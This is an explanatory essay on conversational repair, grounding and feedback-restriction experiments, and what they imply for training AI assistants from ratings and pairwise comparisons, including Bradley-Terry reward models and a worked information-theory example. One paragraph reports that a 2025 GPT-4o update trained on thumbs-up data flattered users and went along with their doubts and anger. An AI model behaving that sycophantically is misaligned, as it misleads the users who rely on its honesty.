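# What conversational repair and grounding teach about learning what people want

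## How do people fix misunderstandings, and how are AI models taught what people want?

Conversational repair is how people point out and fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding as they talk. It is part of grounding, the process by which people work together to establish that a listener has understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. Sociologists have studied repair since the 1970s, mainly from recordings of ordinary talk, and psychologists began studying grounding in the 1980s.

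Conversational repair and grounding matter for AI because an assistant such as ChatGPT should do what its user means, and users seldom spell out everything they mean. Developers teach assistants what people want largely by having people rate answers or choose between two. This leaves little room for an assistant to ask "Which one?" or for a person to say "No, I meant the other". Researchers are now trying to measure how much this limits what assistants learn, and whether clarifying questions, interviews about preferences or users' own corrections can make up for it.

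### How people know they have understood each other

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start from a recorded exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered a question but did not succeed in asking it until Barbara showed that she understood it, whereas on the usual view he asked it as soon as he spoke the words.

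In their model, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence that they understood it. When both phases are complete, the content joins the pair's common ground, which is what they take each other to know and accept. Barbara's "have a car?" is part of the acceptance phase of Alan's question. She understood the first part of the question but wasn't sure of the last phrase she heard, so she asked only about that phrase.

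Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't simply assume it when they see no sign of trouble. The most basic evidence is continued attention. Listeners who keep looking at the speaker are probably still following, while a puzzled look or turning away suggests that they aren't. Acknowledgments such as "uh huh" or a nod are more explicit. A relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question, is usually better evidence, because the listener must have understood something to produce it. The next turn can also expose a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he takes her literally and warns her that he is ticklish.

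Traum objects to this last kind of evidence in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, because a next turn may reflect obliviousness as easily as understanding. He asks whether the reply would have made just as much sense without the earlier utterance. If so, it is weak evidence at best. A short answer to a question is stronger evidence because it would be incoherent on its own. Likewise, AI assistants' replies are nearly always fluent and on topic, but that alone does not establish that the assistant understood what the user meant.

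How much evidence of understanding people need depends on the purpose of the conversation. In Clark and Brennan's account, people seek the mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Friends swapping gossip can leave many details unchecked, but callers to a British directory enquiries service needed the exact number and repeated it back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

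People also try to keep their combined effort low, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. This is why speakers often say something imperfect and let the listener help, which can take less joint effort than working out a flawless version alone. One man who had to identify an abstract figure for a partner described it as a person ice skating "that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one. Even with more effort, he might not have found a flawless description alone, because he didn't know enough about his partner to be sure which words would identify the right figure.

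A vague request is therefore often sensible, provided the listener can ask a question. How easy that is depends on the medium. Face to face, a puzzled look is enough. In letters and email, replies arrive late, so repairs that depend on the other person take much more effort, and writers do better to revise before sending. Typed chat falls in between. Replies come quickly and the text stays on the screen, but neither side can see a frown or say "uh huh" at the right moment.

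### Who starts a repair, who completes it, and where

The vocabulary for repair comes largely from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They chose "repair" over "correction" because much of the repair in their transcripts involved no mistake. People search for a name or replace a word that nobody would have heard as wrong, and many real errors pass without comment. The trouble source is whatever the repair addresses, and any stretch of talk can become one. Sacks and Schegloff had already written that "all talk is repairable" in an unpublished manuscript from about 1971.

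Schegloff and colleagues distinguish starting a repair from completing it, because different people may do each. In one of their recordings, Ken asks whether Al is here today, and Dan says yes. After two seconds Roger says "He is?", and Dan amends his answer to "Well he was." Roger started the repair and Dan completed it. A speaker can also start a repair that the listener completes, as when the speaker cannot recall the first name of a Mr Watts and the listener supplies it. Repair that the listener starts is called other-initiated repair, whoever completes it.

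Nearly all repairs begin within three turns, counting the turn that contains the trouble. In first position, the speaker repairs the trouble during that turn or just after it, often with only a cut-off word or an "uh". In second position, the listener signals a problem in the next turn. In third position, the speaker returns to the original utterance because the listener's reply shows a misunderstanding.

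The order of turns gives speakers the first chance to fix their own words. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often leave a slight gap after the turn ends, which gives the speaker more time to notice the problem. When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even when they clearly know the answer. For example, Ken says that he likes the waiter over there, Al says "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry". Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a pattern in how talk is organised, not a wish on anyone's part. Listeners seldom correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they tend to soften the correction by phrasing it as a guess that begins "You mean...".

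In third-position repair, unlike the other kinds, the listener does not know that anything is wrong, which matters a great deal for AI assistants. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, examined how people discover these misunderstandings. Every reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn, and the person who produced that turn is best placed to notice an error. In one of his examples, set in a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing out shelters. She stops him and explains that she means the roads. The engineer had no reason to ask for clarification because he thought he had understood her.

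Schegloff found that these repairs follow a regular pattern. They usually open with "no", which warns the listener that the speaker is about to go back to something said earlier. The speaker may then reject the mistaken reading ("I don't mean the shelters") before making the repair itself, most often introduced by "I mean". To make the repair, the speaker may contrast the intended meaning with the mistaken one, rephrase, name specifics that the first wording covered, or explain. The listener can then respond again, this time to the intended request.

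Schegloff calls third position the last systematic opportunity to catch a misunderstanding. He found only a handful of later repairs, in which the listener works out from a follow-up question what the original one must have meant. Earlier repairs have resolved most trouble by then. Any that remains is likely to persist, with both parties believing that they agree.

### How often listeners ask, and how precisely

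Schegloff and colleagues worked on English and studied how repair is organised more than how often it happens. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) quantified one part of repair, the repairs that listeners start. They filmed informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Yélî Dnye (spoken in Island Melanesia). For each language, they took ten-minute segments from as many different interactions as they could, about four hours in total, and identified every repair a listener started.

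In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 cases, or one every 1.4 minutes, and 95% of independent cases came within about four minutes of the previous one. These figures leave out the repairs that speakers start on their own words. Schegloff and colleagues had found those to be more common, so the full rate of repair in ordinary talk must be much higher.

The same three kinds of request turned up in every language and accounted on average for 92% of cases. An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without identifying where it is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", identifies the part that needs attention. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject. The listener does more of the work when the request is more specific. "Huh?" takes almost no effort to say, but the speaker typically has to repeat the whole turn. An offer takes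 the listener longer to produce, and the speaker often needs to say only "yeah" in return.

Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners who miss something tend to use the most specific request they can manage. Their statistical model put the chance of an open request, such as "Huh?", at 39% in untroubled conditions, 78% with background noise, and 76% when talk overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. When an open request failed and the listener had to try again, the chance of a second open request was only about 17%. The evidence that listeners are as specific as they can be is indirect, since nobody can tell from a recording exactly how much they caught, but listeners who cared only about their own effort would say "Huh?" every time. Repair added little to the conversation, as the request and solution together were about as long as the single turn they repaired.

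Rank can affect how people fix misunderstandings. Sidnell and Vũ (2024), in *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, studied 96 repairs in recordings of 19 Vietnamese speakers in Hanoi cafés and restaurants. The senior person in a pair regularly said just "huh?" and left the junior to sort out the problem. Juniors rarely did this and tended instead to repeat what the senior had said and ask for confirmation, which takes more effort and shows closer attention. The sample is small, but it suggests that the preference for specific requests describes talk among rough equals better than talk in general. How people divide the work of understanding is partly a social arrangement, and a person and a machine could divide it differently.

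### How ratings and comparisons train an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. The result, called a base model, does not yet answer questions reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

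The best-known method for those later stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps. First, developers show the model many examples of good answers so that it learns the form of a helpful reply. Next, they collect human judgments. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the model writes two answers to one query and a human annotator picks the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives a piece of text a single score. They adjust it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the answers people rejected.

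In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the annotators, even on prompts they never saw, so no person has to read these answers. Its scores can reflect preferences the annotators had no way to express only where those preferences can be guessed from their choices.

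OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training a model on user ratings can go wrong. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes, and judged that the button data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. It still considered the signal useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", although the click alone doesn't show what that was.

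Developers had a good reason to choose such a narrow feedback channel. As Lambert explains, the method grew out of problems that people find hard to specify. Someone may be unable to say what makes one condolence letter better than another but still pick the better one at a glance. A comparison captures that sort of taste, which direct questions might never bring out, and takes very little effort to make.

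Preference training is also now only one part of the later stages of training. Lambert lists it alongside learning from example answers and a newer method that rewards a model for results a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. He credits preference training mainly with teaching style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, an automatic check cannot determine what a particular user had in mind.

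### A report for the board

Suppose a user gives an assistant a long report and writes, "Make this report easier for the board." The assistant returns a shorter version. The user answers, "No, the length was fine, I meant the jargon."

The request is in first position, and its trouble source is the word "easier", which could refer to the length, the vocabulary, the layout or the amount of background. The request is underspecified because it leaves out something the assistant needs to do what the user intends. The shortened report is in second position. It is a relevant next turn, and it shows that the assistant took "easier" to mean "shorter". The user's answer is a third-position repair that closely fits Schegloff's pattern. "No" opens the repair, "the length was fine" rejects the mistaken reading, and "I meant the jargon" identifies what the user meant by "easier".

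The assistant could have brought the trouble to light one step earlier, in second position, by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. "What do you mean?" would have been an open request, leaving the user to start again. "Easier in what way?" would have pointed to the trouble source. "Do you mean shorter?" would have been an offer, and although the guess was wrong, the user would probably have responded with the same information about jargon before the assistant cut anything.

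Now suppose the user had clicked thumbs-down and typed nothing. The record would contain the request, the shortened report and the disapproval, but nothing to connect the disapproval with the word "easier". The user might have found the report too short or still too long, or noticed a missing table or a changed figure. The click wouldn't show that the original length was fine or that the problem was the jargon. In one way it is less useful than "Huh?", which gives the other party a turn to fix the problem. A developer who later trains a model on the click can make such replies less likely, but the click doesn't indicate what should replace them.

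The typed correction lets the assistant fix this report at once, but unless the developers also train on it, the next user who makes the same request may well get the same unwanted cut.

A pairwise comparison might work better than the click, depending on what the annotator sees. An annotator who knew what the user wanted would choose a full-length report in plain words over a shortened one, but developers couldn't tell from that choice whether the vocabulary or the length had decided it. If both candidates were shortened versions with the jargon intact, the annotator would still have to prefer one, and developers couldn't tell from the choice that neither was what the user wanted.

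## What happens when a listener can say only yes or no, or nothing?

The user who clicked thumbs-down on the shortened report had no way to say what was wrong with it. Psychologists have studied similar limits between people since the 1950s by restricting what a listener can send back to a speaker and measuring how well the pair does. Usually the speaker knows the right answer, such as the order of a set of pictures, and the listener has to reproduce it from what they hear.

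*Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) traces this research back to Leavitt and Mueller (1951), who had people describe geometric patterns to listeners. In one condition the listeners gave no feedback. In the others the speaker could see the listeners, get yes-or-no answers, or talk with them freely. According to the textbook chapter *What is Communication?*, the study found that accuracy rises with the amount of feedback. Later experiments help explain why, and show how a limited channel affects each person using it.

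### One-word answers and silence

Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) tested a setup fairly close to a rating button. Catchpole (2006) describes the experiment in detail in *Interaction in dialogue*. A speaker watched a film and then told the plot to a listener, who could respond freely, respond only with single words, or not respond at all. The more feedback speakers received, the better they described the film, judged by how many plot details they mentioned and how accurate and clear they were. Listeners who could respond freely were also better than the others at retelling the story and answering questions about it.

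Catchpole has several objections to the design. The speakers believed that their listeners could always talk, so they may have taken silence to mean that the listener was lost and explained too much, or that everything was clear and explained too little. Listeners in the silent condition were talking into disconnected microphones, so some may have asked a question, heard no answer and lost track of the story. The experimenters also told listeners in the free condition to be as responsive as possible, which could have made them concentrate harder.

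The restriction therefore did harm, but an unknown part of that harm came from speakers misunderstanding the restriction. The rest might carry over to ratings, but this part should not, because a developer who designs a rating form knows that raters can't add anything.

Bavelas and colleagues studied what listeners contribute in two experiments with 63 pairs of strangers. One person in each pair told the other about a close call from their own life. Some of the listeners' responses were generic, such as a nod or "mhm", and would have suited almost any story. Others were specific to the moment. One listener looked concerned just as the narrator described a truck flipping over an embankment, and another finished the narrator's sentence. When the experimenters distracted listeners from the content of the story, the listeners responded less, and specific responses declined the most. The narrators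 then told their stories markedly worse, especially at what should have been the dramatic ending.

A thumbs-up is a generic response in this sense, since it would fit nearly any answer an assistant might give. The comparison is loose, though, because distracted listeners differ from attentive ones in more than the kind of feedback they give, and a narrator who senses that nobody is following may become discouraged.

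Seeing a listener without hearing them seems to help little. *The effect of various channels of feedback on the communication of information* tested 32 pairs over closed-circuit television, varying whether the speaker could hear the listener's responses, see them, or both. Sound improved accuracy, but pictures without sound did not.

### How partners settle on a description

Feedback also changes how people describe the same thing the next time. Krauss and Weinheimer (1966) asked people to describe a few abstract drawings again and again so that a partner could put them in order. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) illustrates the task with a speaker who first called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually just "the martini". When partners could respond with "uh-huh" or "which one?", the average description fell from ten words to two.

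Accounts differ on what happened without feedback. Clark and Bangerter report that speakers who talked into a tape recorder for a future partner did not shorten their descriptions at all. Catchpole reports that they did, but less than speakers who got feedback. If she is right, some of the shortening comes from the speaker's growing familiarity with the drawings. On either account, most of the shortening depended on a partner who could respond. The timing of feedback matters too. Bavelas and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Krauss and others in which just delaying the listener's feedback made speakers use more words.

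Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, showed how partners get from the long description to the short one. They seated Stanford students in pairs with a screen between them. Each student had the same 12 tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order. The pair could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with a new order each time. The man who described a person ice skating "that has two arms?" was one of the directors, and by his sixth attempt he said only "the ice skater".

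Across the eight pairs, directors used 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first trial and 3% in the last, sometimes by repeating a phrase with a rising tone and sometimes with only a doubtful "um". The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%. Only 2% of placements were wrong.

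Descriptions may get shorter partly because fewer figures remain as a pair works through the 12 positions, so it takes less description to pick one out. If that were the only cause, descriptions would shrink about as much on the sixth trial as on the first. Instead, they shrank by 4.6 words per position on the first trial, 1.0 on the second and 0.4 on the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by the sixth trial the partners were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. Part of the pattern may be a floor effect, since an eight-word description has few words left to lose, but the fall in matchers' requests for more detail supports their conclusion.

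Judging by these numbers, a yes-or-no channel probably does more harm when the pair has less common ground. A matcher who could say only "yes" or "no" would have lost very little on the sixth trial. On the first trial, the same restriction would have prevented the requests that matchers made on over a third of placements, and those requests helped to produce the short names that later made "okay" sufficient. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a similar case, in which one pair needed 54 words and six turns for a figure at first, but only four words and two turns by the sixth trial.

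The names are specific to the pair that made them. Different people called one tangram "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". One pair never agreed about a figure, and the director resorted to calling it "your monk and my machine gun". In another experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, people who had needed to distinguish one shoe from two others mostly kept calling it "the dress shoe" after the others were gone. With a new partner, they tended to drop "dress".

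People are also fairly good at noticing when they don't share enough common ground with a speaker to answer a question. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) sent a student around the Stanford campus with a photograph of four types of flowers. He asked people, without pointing, how they would describe the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people described it straight away and the rest asked which he meant. When none stood out, only 15% described one without asking. If he had handed out a form with a box for the colour, most of those people would have had to guess or leave the box blank, and he couldn't have told from the colours he collected that people hadn't understood the question.

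### People who hear everything but cannot ask

An overhearer hears a conversation but can't take part in it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), which draws on Clark's classification of the people present at a conversation, notes that this includes people who listen to a recording later.

Schober and Clark (1989) used overhearers to separate the effect of hearing information from that of being able to respond. They repeated the tangram task with a second listener, who heard the whole exchange between director and matcher and tried to arrange the same figures. These overhearers tended to do worse than the matchers. Kraut and colleagues found the same with film plots.

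The tangram results show how this could happen. The director describes a figure only until the matcher understands and says "okay", and the overhearer may still be looking for it. If the pair settles on "the rice bag" and the overhearer sees a whale, the overhearer has no way to tell them.

Catchpole raises another possibility, that people understand more when someone is talking to them, whether or not they reply. One way to test this is to compare a silent addressee with an overhearer of the same monologue. If the addressee still understood more, at least part of the advantage would come from being addressed rather than from asking questions.

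Overhearers still follow a conversation better than a monologue. Fox Tree (1999) recorded directors describing tangrams either to a partner who could talk or to one who had to keep quiet, then played the recordings to new listeners. Those who heard the dialogues identified more figures correctly. Fox Tree suggested that they benefited from hearing two views of each figure, or from the extra "I mean" and "you know", which may help a listener follow how a description is organised. Catchpole adds that the partner may happen to ask a question the overhearer would have asked. Her own experiments also found that overhearing feedback helps.

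An annotator judging a stranger's exchange with an assistant is in much the same position as these overhearers. Fox Tree's result suggests that the annotator would learn more from a conversation that includes the user's questions and corrections than from a single request and reply.

### Building from recorded instructions

In the most detailed of these comparisons, *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. The models did not resemble anything familiar, so directors couldn't ask for a bridge or a dog. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's blocks and hands, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them, though the two could still talk. Ten more directors recorded their instructions for builders to hear later.

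Pairs with a visible workspace took an average of 90 seconds per model, less than half as long as pairs with a hidden one, and used 213 words compared with 450. But they were hardly more accurate. Only 12 of the 280 models across both groups contained a mistake, and each mistake involved a single block. Pairs who could talk made up for the hidden workspace by talking more. On one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, pairs spent 21% of their time checking that a block was in the right place when the director couldn't see it, and 5% when the director could. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

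With recorded instructions, accuracy collapsed:

| | Talking, workspace hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a mistake | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks with a mistake | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Mistaken models per pair, out of ten | 0 to 2 | 2 to 10 |

These builders could pause and rewind as often as they liked, and the directors could take as long as they wanted before speaking, but that wasn't enough. Recording the instructions also took more of people's time than talking did. Directors spent 274 seconds per model on the recording and builders spent another 245 on the assembly, for a total of 519 seconds. Two people talking for 183 seconds used 366 seconds between them.

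To check whether the errors were the fault of the builders, who could not ask questions, Clark and Krych gave the worst set of recordings to a second builder. The first builder had got all ten models wrong, and the second got nine wrong. This is only one case, but it suggests that the instructions themselves were bad. Directors who could not monitor a builder did not find out which parts of their descriptions were unclear, so they never improved them. If the same holds for requests to an AI assistant, a user whose assistant never asks questions also loses the chance to discover that the request was unclear.

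The visible workspace also shows when a yes or no works well. Builders often held a block just above the spot where they thought it should go and waited. Clark and Krych coded 332 actions by eight of the builders, and about two-thirds were gestures of this kind, made to show the director something. Directors responded to all but five of them, often with just "okay" or "no", or by moving on to the next instruction. A hovering block works like the restricted offers that Dingemanse and colleagues counted in ordinary talk. The builder offers one small interpretation while it is still easy to change, and the director can accept or reject it with one word. In the board report example, the thumbs-down came after the assistant had finished the whole job, and it covered every choice the assistant had made.

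### Where a rating form fits

Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have, each of which affects how people establish that they have understood each other. The first two columns below follow their account, and the third applies the list to a form on which someone rates or compares an assistant's answers.

| Feature | Face to face | Email | Rating form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both people are in the same place | Yes | No | No |
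| Visibility: they can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility: they can hear each other | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive as people produce them | Yes | No | No |
| Simultaneity: both can send at once | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | No | There is no next turn |
| Reviewability: people can go back over a message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can change a message before sending it | No | Yes | Yes |

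A rating form limits what a message can contain, as well as how and when it travels. The list covers only how and when, on the assumption that people can put whatever they like into their messages. It therefore wrongly makes a rating form look much like email, although a user could have explained the problem with the report by email and could not with a rating. For AI training, the limit on content is probably the more serious restriction.

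Clark and Brennan's list of communication costs, by which they mean effort, shows more of the difference. The speaker has to formulate and produce a message, and the addressee has to receive and understand it. Both put effort into starting the conversation, changing speakers, showing each other things, coordinating their timing, and dealing with delays, mistakes and repairs. How much effort each of these takes depends on the medium, and people adapt to the medium they are using.

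Raters still have to read the answers, but a rating form takes almost all the effort out of formulating and producing a message, which is why developers can collect so many ratings. The work of understanding shifts to the developer, who has to infer from many clicks what people objected to. The form doesn't allow changes of speaker or repairs, so a rater who knows exactly what went wrong and would gladly spend a minute explaining it can't.

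### Ordinary conversation is not a perfect standard

Even people who can talk freely sometimes misunderstand each other. Keysar and Henly (2002) had speakers say ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers overestimated their success, often believing that the listener had understood when the listener had not. Deliberately ambiguous sentences probably produce more failures than everyday talk does, but the overestimation matters because a speaker who wrongly thinks that everything is clear has no reason to offer a repair.

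Listeners don't always expose the problem either. Some misunderstand without realising it, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point to others who only pretend to have understood.

Researchers also disagree about how much speakers tailor what they say. Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that conversation works largely because people automatically copy each other's words and grammar, and so come to think about the situation in the same way. They think speakers reason about what a partner knows only when they have attention to spare. Catchpole describes an experiment by Haywood, Pickering and Branigan (2005) in which partners took turns telling each other to move objects, using instructions such as "Put the penguin in the cup on the star". If there are two penguins and one is standing in a cup, this instruction is ambiguous, and saying "the penguin that's in the cup" would make it clear. Speakers did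 add "that's" more often when the scene was ambiguous, but whether their partner had just used it was a more reliable influence. In other experiments, speakers failed to remove such ambiguities at all.

Copying how a partner describes something usually helps, but it can also cause problems. Garrod and Clark (1993) found that seven-year-olds describing a maze kept using their partner's way of describing it even when they needed a new one.

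People with the right training depend less on immediate feedback. Clark and Krych note that reporters and novelists get none and still mostly make themselves understood, apparently because they have learned to revise with a reader in mind. The directors in their Lego experiment were students improvising descriptions of awkward shapes. A user who drafts a careful brief for an assistant is somewhere between those two groups, and would probably lose less from a silent listener than the students did.

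### From Lego models to wishes

These experiments support the conclusion that when people lack shared terms for something, the person who has to act does much better if they can question the person who knows than if they only hear the same words. The evidence comes from several tasks and research groups. However, the samples are small, and the best-documented studies used pairs of students who both wanted to finish the task correctly, so the gap between 5% and 39% is not a reliable estimate of how much AI assistants lose.

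The experiments also mostly silence the listener, who doesn't know the answer, whereas preference training restricts the rater, who knows what a good answer looks like but can only click. In a Lego version of preference training, the builder would assemble two complete models and the director could only point to the one closer to the prototype. None of these studies tried that. Directors who could talk but got no response already did badly, so directors who could only point would probably need many more rounds, but this is a guess.

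Yes-or-no answers can be enough for some tasks. Twelve tangrams can be arranged in about 479 million orders, and 29 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more possibilities than that. A matcher who asked well-chosen questions could therefore find the right order with not many more than 29 answers, provided that both people already had names for the figures. The difficulty on the first trial was that they didn't have these names. Requests such as "make this easier for the board" are harder still, because nobody has a list of all the reports the assistant could write.

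The largest difference is that the experiments had a fixed target. In the Lego task, the director had the finished model on the table, and the experimenter could check every block against it. A person who wants something from an assistant may have only a rough idea of it, and may change that idea on seeing a draft. The tangram task was a little like this, since partners often worked out together how to see a figure, but the correct order never depended on what they decided. When someone's wishes are still forming, a question from the assistant may shape the answer as well as reveal it, and there is no finished model to check the answer against.

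Developers do have one advantage over the Lego builders. They can pool clicks from thousands of people, so one person's slip or odd taste matters little. That should help a model learn what people usually mean by "easier". It helps much less when a user means something unusual, and the tangram pairs, with their rice bags and whales, suggest that people often describe the same thing in different ways.

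## What does a rating or a comparison tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

A developer who wants to learn from clicks has to assume something about why people click. Most reward models rest on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a hidden score, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

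P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the gap x between two answers' scores into the probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring one. With no gap, each answer has a 50% chance. People choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible.

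Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps between scores matter. The scores therefore have no zero point, and a choice between two excellent reports can leave the same record as a choice between two useless ones.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

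Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this reasoning to many other kinds of feedback, with robots in mind. In their account, a person picks one option from a set, and a mapping links each option to something the robot could do. The set may be on display, or the learner may have to work out what else the person could have done. The learner assumes that people tend to pick options that stand for behaviour they like:

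P(option) is proportional to e^(β × r(behaviour the option stands for))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two outputs and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table lists four of the kinds of feedback Jeon and colleagues cover.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on display | The chosen output |
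| Reward or punishment | Approval or disapproval | Approval stands for what the robot did, disapproval for what the person had expected |
| Correction (a physical push) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's original path, bent to fit the push |
| Language | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

Comparisons are the simplest feedback to interpret because the person directly chooses an output. Disapproval is harder to use because the learner has to know what the person expected, as with the thumbs-down on the shortened board report.

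Language needs the most elaborate mapping. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A learner can rule out this reading only by considering what else the person might have said. This is risky, because a learner that is wrong about the alternatives will draw the wrong conclusion from what the person did say.

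The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks a nudge would not have been enough. A form with only two buttons can't capture this information because it doesn't let people choose another kind of feedback.

### The board report in numbers

Suppose a user asks the assistant to "Make this report easier for the board", and the assistant thinks it equally likely that the user wants the report shorter or plainer. If the user wants it shorter, a short draft scores 2 points more than a long one, and vocabulary makes no difference. If the user wants it plainer, a plain draft scores 2 points more than a technical one, and length makes no difference.

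An assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the user cares about brevity or that the user cares about plain language. It shows the user a short plain draft and a long technical one. The user will choose the short plain draft with probability 0.88 under either hypothesis, so that choice leaves both at 50%. Even if a hundred users made the same choice, their choices would not show which quality they cared about.

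A short technical draft against a long plain one is a much better test. The user chooses the short one with probability 0.88 if "shorter" is right and 0.12 if "plainer" is right, so either choice leaves the assistant 88% sure of one hypothesis. Information theory measures this progress in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If feedback points to the right hypothesis with probability p, the average gain is

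1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.47 bits when p is 0.88. If the user instead says what they meant, and the assistant comes away with the right hypothesis 95% of the time, the gain is about 0.71 bits.

| Feedback | Chance if "shorter" is right | Chance if "plainer" is right | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses short plain over long technical | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
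| Clicks thumbs-down on short technical | 50% | 88% | 0.13 bits |
| Chooses short technical over long plain | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Says "I meant the length" | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

The thumbs-down row uses Jeon and colleagues' formula and assumes that a user who wanted a shorter report expected the draft they got. The formula then makes that user equally likely to approve or disapprove. That is too high a chance of disapproval, since few satisfied users would click thumbs-down half the time. A more realistic figure would make the click more informative, but only because the assistant is choosing between just two hypotheses.

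With two possible meanings, a spoken correction has only a modest advantage over comparisons, because two well-chosen comparisons yield about 0.69 bits, nearly as much as the correction. The advantage grows with the number of possible meanings. Suppose "easier" is equally likely to refer to length, vocabulary, layout or background. A comparison that splits the four into two pairs still yields 0.47 bits, and no choice between two drafts can yield more than one bit. A correction that is still right 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three meanings, yields about 1.63 bits.

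The user may also want something the assistant hasn't thought of, such as the recommendation on the first page. If neither draft does this, the user has no reason to prefer either and picks at random. Each pick still pushes the assistant towards "shorter" or "plainer". After any odd number of picks between the short technical draft and the long plain one, the assistant will be at least 88% sure of a wrong hypothesis. The user could supply the missing hypothesis in one sentence.

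Pukdee and colleagues have a general measure, called connectivity, of the problem with the first pair of drafts. Roughly, connectivity is low when two ways of scoring answers predict nearly the same choices on the pairs people compared but disagree about answers that come up later. If every short draft is also plain, connectivity is zero for the two hypotheses, no matter how many pairs people judge.

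They also measured connectivity on real data, fitting reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and testing them all on general requests from one of the four. Two safety-focused collections had low connectivity to the test, and their models picked the better answer 74% and 75% of the time. A model fitted to comparisons from the same collection as the test was right 82% of the time. Connectivity explains only part of this difference, since the collection with the highest connectivity came second, at 78%.

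### What perfect comparisons still leave open

Better pairs would solve the board-report problem if the assistant had listed the right hypotheses. Other problems would remain even with unlimited comparisons from people who never made mistakes.

Suppose that of every 100 users who ask for an easier report, 60 want it shorter and 40 want it in plainer words, and the assistant can't tell them apart, so it has to treat them all the same way. Each user gives 10 points if the assistant makes only the change they wanted, 0 if it makes only the other change, and 9 if it does some of both. Doing some of both has the highest average, at 9 points, compared with 6 for cutting and 4 for simplifying the words. Yet 60% of users prefer cutting to either alternative.

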